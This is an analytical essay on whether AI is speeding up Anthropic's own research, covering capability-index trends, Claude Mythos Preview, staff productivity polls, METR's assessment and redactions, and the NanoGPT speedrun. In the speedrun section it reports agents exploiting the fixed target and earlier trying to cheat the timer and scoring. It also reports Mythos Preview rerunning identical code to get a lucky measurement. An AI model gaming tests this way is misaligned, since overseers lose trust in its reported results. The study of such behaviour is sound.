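Estimates for other models are too uncertain to fill the gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, using about 2.7 × 10^25 operations of training compute. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, using about 6.6 × 10^25. If the ECI rises 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the extra compute accounts for about 6 of the 20 points. The remaining 14 imply that efficiency grew about 7x a year. But Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5's compute runs from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and that alone puts efficiency growth anywhere from 2.6x to 20x a year. The low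 end would mean that software progress didn't speed up from the usual estimate of 3x.

Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. The index records their scores at high-effort settings without adjusting for this extra compute, so some of the apparent software progress comes from running models for longer.

The date of the bend is evidence against AI having caused it, but AI could still have helped sustain the faster trend. By late 2025 researchers did have coding agents, and scores were still rising at about 15 points a year. If growth in other inputs had slowed by then, AI may have made up for part of the slowdown.

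### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the system card, the document that reports a model's tests and risks, Anthropic had to judge whether Mythos Preview could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy defines this roughly as automation fitting two years of progress into one, so the same speedup from more staff or compute would not count.

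Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Using only the models that had set a new high, it compared the slope of the trend before and after a break, placing the break at each of the three previous models in turn. The slope after the break was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it.

The range is wide because little data follows each break. The 4.3x ratio comes from a break at Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, which leaves only two points on the later line. If Mythos Preview had come out one month later with the same score, the ratio would have been 2.9x. The score itself is also uncertain, since few benchmarks are hard enough to measure such a capable model. Anthropic reports that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data or the method.

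Anthropic also uses this measure to argue that it can be "reasonably sure" AI is not accelerating progress if progress as a whole has not accelerated. That seems wrong, since AI can keep the rate of progress steady when growth in other inputs slows.

The trend did speed up, but Anthropic gives several reasons for not attributing this to AI. The most direct is that the people involved confirmed in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic concludes that the gains it can identify came from human research. It hasn't published what the advances were, although it gave external reviewers more detail.

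Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it checked only the positive claims.

Anthropic also argues that any AI help that went into Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so even if AI caused the bend in the capability trend, that would not show what Mythos Preview itself could do for research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, objects that this is backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up progress a great deal, a stronger one should do even more. Mythos Preview's effect on later work would show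 up only in later measurements, such as METR's estimate, made that autumn, of a 1.9x pace at Anthropic.

### A larger training run, or catching up

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's index in two months. He thinks the most plausible explanations are that the result is a fluke, that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, or that Anthropic increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests to him that it is about five times as large.

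A training run about 2.2 times as large as the trend implied, rather than five times, would be enough to explain the jump. Six months of progress in two puts Mythos Preview four months ahead of schedule, or about 5 points at 15.5 points a year. Each increase in compute by a factor of e adds 6.5 points. The estimate is approximate because Anthropic's scale differs from Epoch AI's and a model's price depends on more than its size. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the run was unusually large.

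If a larger training run caused the jump, progress should slow towards the old trend, since a company can't enlarge its training runs that much every two months. Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, released seven weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, did not advance beyond it. That is consistent with a one-off jump, but it is weak evidence because Opus 4.8 belongs to a cheaper line of models.

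Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic was catching up. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 points behind Gemini 3 Pro when both came out in November 2025, though the margins of error overlap. Todd cites outside estimates that put Mythos Preview roughly on the industry-wide trend. Anthropic could therefore have jumped above its own trend by reaching a level that the industry was about to reach anyway. Copying its competitors would also have saved it some research effort.

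Both explanations are consistent with Anthropic's statement about human research, because people could have found a better method and then used it in a larger training run.

### What a fourfold uplift would mean

Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Anthropic later disclosed that this was an informal, opt-in poll on Slack with 130 responses.

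Anthropic argues that the pace of progress rises much less than the roughly 4x uplift it observed, because promising ideas need testing at scale, which takes compute. It puts the overall effect below 2x and estimates that reaching 2x would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about 40x.

Greenblatt thinks the fourfold figure is probably wrong and that, if it were right, Anthropic would be much closer to a doubling. He notes that "productivity uplift" can mean several things. If staff would take four times as long to do their current work without AI, that is a 4x uplift in one sense, but some of that work might not be worth doing without AI. He prefers to ask how much faster every employee would have to work, at everything including meetings and thinking, for the company to be as well off without AI. He estimates about 1.55x, with low confidence.

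He converts uplift into algorithmic progress by raising it to the power of 0.55, so an uplift of 4x makes algorithmic progress 2.15x as fast. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't affect, so overall progress becomes 1.75x as fast. An uplift of 5.3x would double the overall pace. These results depend heavily on the exponent. With exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, which he considers somewhat plausible, the same 4x uplift makes overall progress 1.3x and 2.1x as fast.

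Much of the disagreement with Anthropic could come down to λ. Greenblatt assumes that if staff worked twice as fast with twice the experiment compute, algorithms would improve twice as fast, which amounts to a λ of 1. This is more reasonable for faster researchers than for additional ones, who partly duplicate each other's work. A λ of 0.5 would make a doubling far harder to reach:

| Assumptions | Pace of progress with 4x uplift | Uplift needed to double the pace |
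|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research: exponent of 0.55, two thirds of progress from algorithms | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| Researchers have a weight of one third, λ = 1, software progress only | 1.6x | 8x |
| Researchers have a weight of one third, λ = 0.5, software progress only | 1.3x | 64x |
| Anthropic's estimate | Below 2x | About 40x |

Anthropic doesn't explain its calculation, so its 40x figure could also reflect doubts about the survey. Greenblatt asks the company to publish the model behind the figure or let a third party review it.

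Any AI uplift in the development of Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models. Todd reports that the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was a 2x uplift from Opus 4.6, and he suspects such estimates are too high. Even if that estimate is right, progress would be only about 1.3x as fast by Greenblatt's formula, well below the lowest slope ratio of 1.86x. Opus 4.6 also came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the researchers probably had weaker models for much of the work. This argument seems to be better evidence than the interviews that AI was not the main cause of the faster trend, because outsiders can at least check the arithmetic.

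More activity doesn't always mean more progress. In one example from the system card, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished optimising a program. Most of them reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

### METR's review of the February risk report

Anthropic had used staff opinion in a similar way for Opus 4.6. Its February 2026 risk report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from that model automating research. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk.

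METR considered the sample of 16 a minor problem and the answer options a more serious one. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

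The framing may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title named the higher safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the table containing the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up with the five employees whose initial answers implied a higher risk. METR thought this could bias the results towards lower risk, though it saw no reason to believe there had been strong pressure. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

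Based on its randomised trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. This doubt applies to the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview too.

METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress enormously before full automation. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people chose only the overall direction. A survey about replacing researchers could miss this kind of acceleration.

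METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The review was also limited because Anthropic could veto its publication, though Anthropic requested no redactions.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers acceleration without full automation unlikely by default, because a large amount of talent and compute already goes into improving models. It expects that a dramatic speed-up would require AI either to replace many senior researchers or to be extremely skilled at some central part of the work, which would be obvious to staff. But Anthropic relies heavily on the judgement of one of its officers, who drew on conversations with employees and observations of their work.

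### What interviews can and cannot show

Interviews can show where a particular idea came from. The people who worked on an advance can say whether a model proposed it and whether they had already planned the key experiment. Anthropic's follow-up on the early claims about Mythos Preview shows that interviews can correct an exaggerated story.

It is hard for researchers to say how long their work would have taken without AI. Suppose that, without AI, a researcher would spend 100 days thinking about an idea and two days on each of 100 experiments. If AI saves her half a day on each experiment, she finishes in 250 days instead of 300, or 1.2x as fast. Because the idea was entirely hers, she might well say that she had no significant help from AI.

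Anthropic asked about significant help as well as where the idea came from, so its interviews could have picked up some of this. But it hasn't said what counted as significant, and a researcher may not notice small savings or may overestimate them. She may also not know that AI helped a colleague fix the tools she used, or that AI freed chips for her experiments by catching a faulty run early.

The interviews also covered only the advances Anthropic could identify, and Anthropic doesn't report how much of the bend those advances explain. AI might have contributed to many small improvements that the interviews left out. External tests suggest that the earlier models could have helped with some real research problems. On an unpublished machine-learning task with five key insights, Opus 4.6 rediscovered two and Mythos Preview rediscovered four.

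A model that carries out a person's idea still adds to research effort if it saves that person time, so its work counts toward the AI multiplier. METR recommended that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency and its spending on each research input. Those records would help analysts estimate AI's whole contribution, including time saved on routine experiments.

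## METR's assessment of Anthropic in 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including many of these records, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In its assessment, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Readers cannot verify much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

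### The data METR had

The assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and worked closely with two researchers they believed knew more than anyone else there about measuring acceleration.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of the data. The data cover benchmark scores for internal models, past figures for algorithmic efficiency, training compute by area of work, headcount, spending on AI agents, and records of which staff were responsible for which advances. These are most of the quantities the accounting requires. Anthropic declined a few requests that it considered too sensitive.

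The data included several unreleased Anthropic models, one of them from 2022. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw these models' scores but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

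To put released and unreleased models on one timeline, METR could use the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees. This date is better than the public launch because a model can start helping with research as soon as staff have it, and because launch dates also depend on how long a company waits. If a company used to hold each model back for four months and now holds it back for one, its public scores will rise faster for a while even if its research hasn't sped up.

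METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations.

### A 1.9x rise in benchmark scores

METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

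METR's overall estimate is a separate judgement based on more than benchmarks, including evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and results that can be graded. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. NDTV reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as a year ago, but METR's claim covers only well-specified tasks and compares the current rate with a 19-month average.

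The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the method of analysis. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty varies across the test tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation fits the earlier evidence that Anthropic was catching up with the industry when it announced Mythos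 Preview.

A one-time jump is hard to distinguish from a lasting acceleration at first. Suppose a company's scores normally rise 10 points a year, then it releases a model 5 points above the trend and returns to its old pace. Six months after the jump, scores will have risen 10 points instead of the usual 5, so the pace will seem to have doubled. After a full year, they will have risen 15 points instead of 10, and the apparent acceleration will have fallen to 1.5x.

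The unreleased models are therefore important evidence of whether the acceleration is continuing. thezvi concedes that the public models alone could support a valid case for a single step at Mythos and no other change in pace. In that case, adding newer models should have lowered the estimate, but it rose from the 1.7x in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 to 1.9x. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that the second figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three more models are still not many, and Anthropic could have had two lucky jumps in a year, but a continuing acceleration now seems more likely.

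METR thought it might have overestimated the acceleration because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace would have been 20% faster than METR's baseline, the acceleration is 1.6x instead of 1.9x.

The index also consists of tasks whose results are easy to check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so scores could rise much faster than the ability to do messier work, such as deciding which experiments to run. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was unsure whether the acceleration extended beyond tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

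The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. The pace may rise again as Anthropic automates more research tasks.

### How METR divided the credit

METR, which had seen Anthropic's compute figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Outsiders have not seen those figures, but a rough calculation supports the conclusion. Scores on Epoch AI's index had been rising about 15.5 points a year, and multiplying training compute by e adds 6.5 points. If half of the 15.5 points came from compute, training compute was growing about 3.3x a year. For compute alone to raise the pace by a factor of 1.9, it would have had to grow about 28x a year. Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about 4x a year.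 The 28x is approximate because Anthropic's index uses a different scale from Epoch's, but it is too far above 4x for the error to change the conclusion.

With training compute ruled out, the remaining causes are AI assistance, additional researchers, additional experiment compute, and good luck or good ideas that had little to do with the other three. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It stressed that this estimate was subjective and very uncertain, and that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

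Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up was due to AI. One researcher reportedly told METR that some ideas once went untested because each took a day or two to code, and that with AI the team now tests many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR heard that AI mostly helped people do research and made few fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that this would soon change.

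The change of cause during the year is plausible. A one-off boost, such as a new training method, speeds up progress only for a while. If one started the acceleration in late 2025, something else must have been sustaining the pace by October 2026. AI assistance is the obvious candidate because the models and the ways people used them were both improving quickly. Growth in experiment compute could also have sustained it.

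METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also doesn't measure how much of the past year's progress came from additional experiments.

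### The 12-fold polls

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, conducted through emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to the Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

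Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity is not the same as the company's overall pace.

If the 12-fold uplift were real, Redwood Research's conversion from uplift to overall progress would put Anthropic's pace at 2.9 times what it would be without AI, near the top of METR's range. The previous poll figure of about 6x would imply 2.1x. If the polls and the conversion were both right, Anthropic's pace would have risen by nearly 40% within a few months, but nothing in METR's public findings suggests so large a change.

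The employee polls may well overstate AI uplift by a factor of three or more without contradicting METR's conclusion. On METR's central figures, AI alone raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate, since it supplied about 80% of an increase equal to 0.9 times that rate. Under Redwood's conversion, that pace corresponds to an uplift of 3.8x, less than a third of what employees reported. Kwa calculates from the amount of merged code that coding agents alone have given Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2x. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

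### How much research effort a 1.9x pace requires

The accounting gives another way to judge the attribution. Suppose Anthropic's scores used to rise 10 points a year, 5 from growing training compute and 5 from better software, and now rise 19. If the growth of training compute didn't speed up, it still adds 5 points, which leaves 14 for software. Software progress is then 2.8 times as fast as before, while overall progress is 1.9 times as fast.

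With λ at 0.5, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of research effort. Making it 2.8 times as fast therefore takes 2.8 × 2.8, or nearly eight times as much effort as the old trend would have supplied. The result depends on both assumptions:

| Share of earlier growth from training compute | Software progress | Effort needed, λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.39 (Stockfish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
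| None | 1.9x as fast | 1.9x trend | 3.6x trend | 5.2x trend |
| One third | 2.35x | 2.35x | 5.5x | 8.9x |
| Half | 2.8x | 2.8x | 7.8x | 14x |
| Two thirds | 3.7x | 3.7x | 14x | 29x |

The required effort depends just as much on the measured rate. With compute's share at half and λ at 0.5, a rate of 1.5x, the low end of METR's confidence interval, requires four times the trend level of effort, while 2.8x, the high end, requires 21 times. The 1.4x figure that includes other developers' models requires only 3.2 times.

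METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but growth could have slowed, which would make the software gain larger. If compute's contribution had fallen from 5 points a year to 2.5, software would now be adding 16.5 points a year. Software progress would then be 3.3 times as fast, which would take 11 times the trend level of effort.

All of these figures describe the moment when progress speeds up. If ideas get harder to find, sustaining the faster pace takes more and more effort. Suppose efficiency was tripling every year before the acceleration. At 2.8 times that logarithmic rate, it grows about 22x a year, so after one year it is more than seven times as high as on the old trend. Sustaining the pace at that point takes 57 times the trend level of effort if β is 0.5, or 20 times if λ and β are both 1.

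A research effort 57 times above trend at Anthropic in October 2026 is hard to believe, so one or more of the assumptions must be wrong for this case. Benchmarks of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the progress. Reinforcement learning may also have made many easy ideas available, so that research didn't get harder for a year or two. That would fit METR's remark that it had not observed strongly diminishing returns. With β at zero, effort of about eight times trend would be enough throughout the year.

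Even an eightfold rise in research effort is hard to reconcile with METR's attribution if AI helps only researchers. If AI supplied 80% of the rise on a log scale, it multiplied research effort by 5.2 and other inputs multiplied it by 1.5. But if researchers have a weight of one third and AI has no effect on experiment compute, a 12-fold uplift to researchers raises effort only 2.3x. Reaching 5.2x would take an uplift of about 140x, which nobody claims.

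Hiring doesn't explain the software gain either. For additional researchers to account for only a fifth of it, they would have had to make progress 1.36 times as fast. Even with λ at 1, that would have required 2.5 times as many researchers as Anthropic's already steep trend implied. The employee who named hiring as the biggest factor may have been thinking of a few exceptional people, whose contribution a headcount would not capture.

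METR's conclusion therefore fits best with assumptions like Redwood's, where speeding up researchers matters a lot and has only mildly diminishing returns. Alternatively, AI may also be helping researchers choose better experiments or run them with less compute, so that each chip contributes more. The public evidence isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart, but METR's figures for algorithmic efficiency and compute use might be.

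### Experiment compute as a rival explanation

Three weeks after the assessment, Karthik Tadepalli published a different objection in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Tadepalli argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. The additional compute would then account for part of what METR credits to AI.

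The argument uses Redwood's formula in a fuller form:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by K and the company also multiplies R&D compute by K, software progress rises by a factor of K. On a log scale, 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half, and that this strengthens the case for regulation that restricts R&D compute.

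The weak point is the assumption that compute rises in full proportion to the uplift. With an uplift of 4x, Anthropic would have needed four times as much R&D compute as its old trend would have supplied, and that trend was already steep. Its total spending on compute was growing only about 4x a year, and research got only part of the increase. The company could have moved chips from other uses to experiments, but METR hasn't publicly shown that it did.

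Labour's share of the gains depends heavily on how far R&D compute rose above its trend. If uplift was 4x and compute rose to only 1.5 times its trend, labour accounts for about 81% of their joint effect. The share falls to 62% if compute rose to 2.8 times its trend. Tadepalli's objection is right in principle, since ruling out faster growth in training compute does not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. The size of the correction depends on the actual increase in R&D compute, which Anthropic knows but has not made public.

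How much of the gain is "due to AI" also depends on the question being asked. The accounting set out earlier treats experiment compute as an ordinary input, whatever the reason for buying it, so the additional chips reduce the AI multiplier. But if Anthropic bought them only because AI had made experiments so quick to set up, someone asking what would have happened without AI assistance could reasonably credit AI with all of the gain. AI should not get all the credit if the question is whether progress could go on accelerating with a fixed stock of chips.

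### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to thezvi, the redactions covered the detailed description of the data and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. They also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR controlled its own conclusions and could say where they depended on something Anthropic had removed.

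Outsiders can check the published benchmark estimate to some extent, but METR's estimate of AI's share rests partly on redacted evidence. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. If the evidence had been published, other analysts could have tried their own interpretations, and Tadepalli could have replaced an assumption about compute with a figure. Publication still might not have settled the question, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

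Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

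Both reasons are believable, and both also serve the interests of the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. The roadmap argument is strongest for specific training methods and much weaker for aggregate figures such as growth in headcount and experiment compute. Those figures would help an analyst estimate AI's contribution to progress, but a competitor couldn't learn from them how to train a better model.

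McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much." He promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands relative to its safety policy.

Other readers drew stronger conclusions. thezvi considers the result consistent with what AI companies had been saying for months, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the acceleration will keep building, which neither METR's single ratio for the past year nor its tentative view of bottlenecks can establish. thezvi also wants Congress to obtain the unredacted report. The Indian Express reports that some safety researchers and commentators worried that Anthropic was speeding towards a dangerous level of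 capability while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the industry to slow down.

### Anthropic's threshold

Only a doubling caused by AI meets the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so an outside estimate of 1.9x or 2x is not enough to show whether the company has crossed it.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered an overall effect above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

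METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the main assessment. In it, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic published two more figures in the autumn. thezvi cites an estimate of at least 1.5x from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's assessment, and the 1.7x from the card for Haiku 5.5. These figures and METR's 1.9x are successive estimates of roughly the same year, so they don't show that Anthropic's pace rose by a quarter in six weeks. The 1.5x is also a lower bound, and the 1.7x and 1.9x differ in which models they include.

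Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The published central estimates fall somewhat short of it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI has made progress 1.67 times as fast. Adding AI's share of the increase to the old pace instead gives 1.8x, which is also below two.

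Small changes in the assumptions would bring Anthropic to the 2x threshold. If AI's share stayed at 80%, an overall acceleration of about 2.7x would be enough, or 2.25x on the more generous way of counting, and both are within METR's range of 1.3x to 3x. The choice of baseline could also change the result. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with a period when researchers already had some AI assistance, so its ratio leaves out AI's contribution during that period. If AI was already making progress 1.25 times as fast then, today's pace without AI would equal the pace measured then, and AI's full effect would be exactly 2x. However, 1.25x seems rather high for an average over 2024 and most of 2025, given how little the early coding tools could do.

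Under Tadepalli's correction, however, AI would account for only 44% of a doubling and would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast, well below the threshold. Both Cotra's reading and Tadepalli's fit the same benchmark scores. Anthropic could narrow the gap between them by publishing how fast its research staff and experiment compute have grown since October 2025.

For some purposes, the cause of the acceleration hardly matters. McCandlish writes that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, and a dangerous capability arrives just as early if additional chips produced it. A threshold for total progress would cover that case and be easier for outsiders to check. The existing threshold covers a narrower danger, that AI systems will speed up their own development faster than people can respond. Judging that danger requires separating AI's contribution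 from other causes, which METR could do only roughly, even with access to Anthropic's data.

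## Measuring AI's contribution directly

Researchers can measure AI's contribution directly, rather than infer it from a trend, by giving people and AI systems the same problem and comparing what each achieves per dollar. They can also vary a research team's inputs and see what changes.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, as fast as possible. Entrants must train on eight H100 chips until the model reaches a fixed score at predicting web text. They can change almost anything else, including the network design and the optimiser. The contest began in May 2024 with a training time of about 45 minutes. By April 2026, 82 records had brought the time below two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up.

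Fixing the target and the chips removes several problems that make company trends hard to interpret. Nobody can set a record by buying newer chips or more of them, and methods that only help in much larger training runs don't count. Every entry has to reach the same score, so no capability index is needed. The speed-up is therefore close to a gain in algorithmic efficiency, but the contest measures time instead of calculations, so an entry that uses the chips more fully also counts as progress.

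A 33-fold gain in two years is about 6x a year, but most of it came early, when entrants mainly brought in techniques that others had already worked out. In the roughly fifteen months since January 2025, when the entries became mostly original, training time has fallen by 57%, a speedup of about 2x a year.

*Expenditure horizon* (METR, 2026) used the contest to compare the cost of human and AI research. METR first interviewed two prolific entrants who had together set 25 of the records. They recalled spending about 140 hours on six records worth 9.8% in total, or 14 hours per 1%.

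METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 use the code and discussion to estimate the human effort behind every record. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. For the six records where entrants gave their own estimates, Claude's were 37% lower, so METR scaled the average up to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The true cost could easily be twice as high. One entrant also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR didn't count. That is 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24-hour average for the six records. METR also left out the cost of chips, but this matters much less because each entrant spent only $3,000–4,000 on them in total.

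The hours needed for a 1% gain stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR notes that this implies a β of about zero, meaning that ideas did not get harder to find, but doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The entrants thought that good ideas were running out while their tools and intuition improved. The data may also be too rough to show a change, because with Stockfish's β of 0.48 and a λ of 1, doubling efficiency would have raised the hours by only about 40%.

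### What six AI models achieved

METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026. The money had to cover running the model and renting 32 H100s for its experiments. METR defines a model's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the model and a person would make equal progress. The model makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

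GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training the most, by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 sped it up by about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, people would have sped it up by about 4% for $10,000.

The contest's maintainer thought about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be worth keeping. GPT-5.5 found a faster way to load data by timing its own training steps, which the maintainer called the "coolest one" of the batch. But it also produced about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to settings. Some changes exploited the fact that runs ended at a set target, for example by freezing part of the network just before the model reached it. Agents had tried to cheat more directly in earlier versions of the task, so METR put the timer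 and the scoring in files they couldn't edit.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If METR underestimated the cost of human research, its main figures understate how well the AI models did. METR also thinks the agents wasted money on experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. But it doubts that cheaper experiments would have changed the horizons much, because the agents' gains tended to level off.

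METR suggests that the levelling off occurs because agents can find only some types of improvement. Under that explanation, a new AI model brings a burst of cheap gains, and then people have to do the rest. If research at AI companies works the same way, the AI multiplier would jump with each new model and then fall back as the agents ran out of improvements they could find. An agent that kept pace with people at any budget would have no expenditure horizon, so METR would instead report the agent's cost per 1% gain, as it does for people.

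The results are already dated, because METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. Newer models may also have learned the answers in training. METR set aside some earlier runs that started from a 2024 record because Opus 4.7 had proposed improvements it knew from later entries. No model showed such knowledge of records after March 2026, but METR doesn't know whether the companies train their models on the contest.

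### From the speedrun to frontier training

A speedrun entry runs in less than two minutes, although entrants have to average many runs. Testing whether a new training method works in a frontier model may cost a company millions of dollars in compute, so an agent there could try far fewer ideas. Compute hardly limits speedrun entrants. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The contest therefore provides little evidence about whether AI researchers could make rapid progress without more experiment compute.

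The contest also leaves out better training data and reinforcement learning, which may account for much of the recent progress at AI companies. The value of some methods also changes with scale, so a gain in such a small model may grow or shrink in a large one. Some results do carry over, such as Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun that is now widely used.

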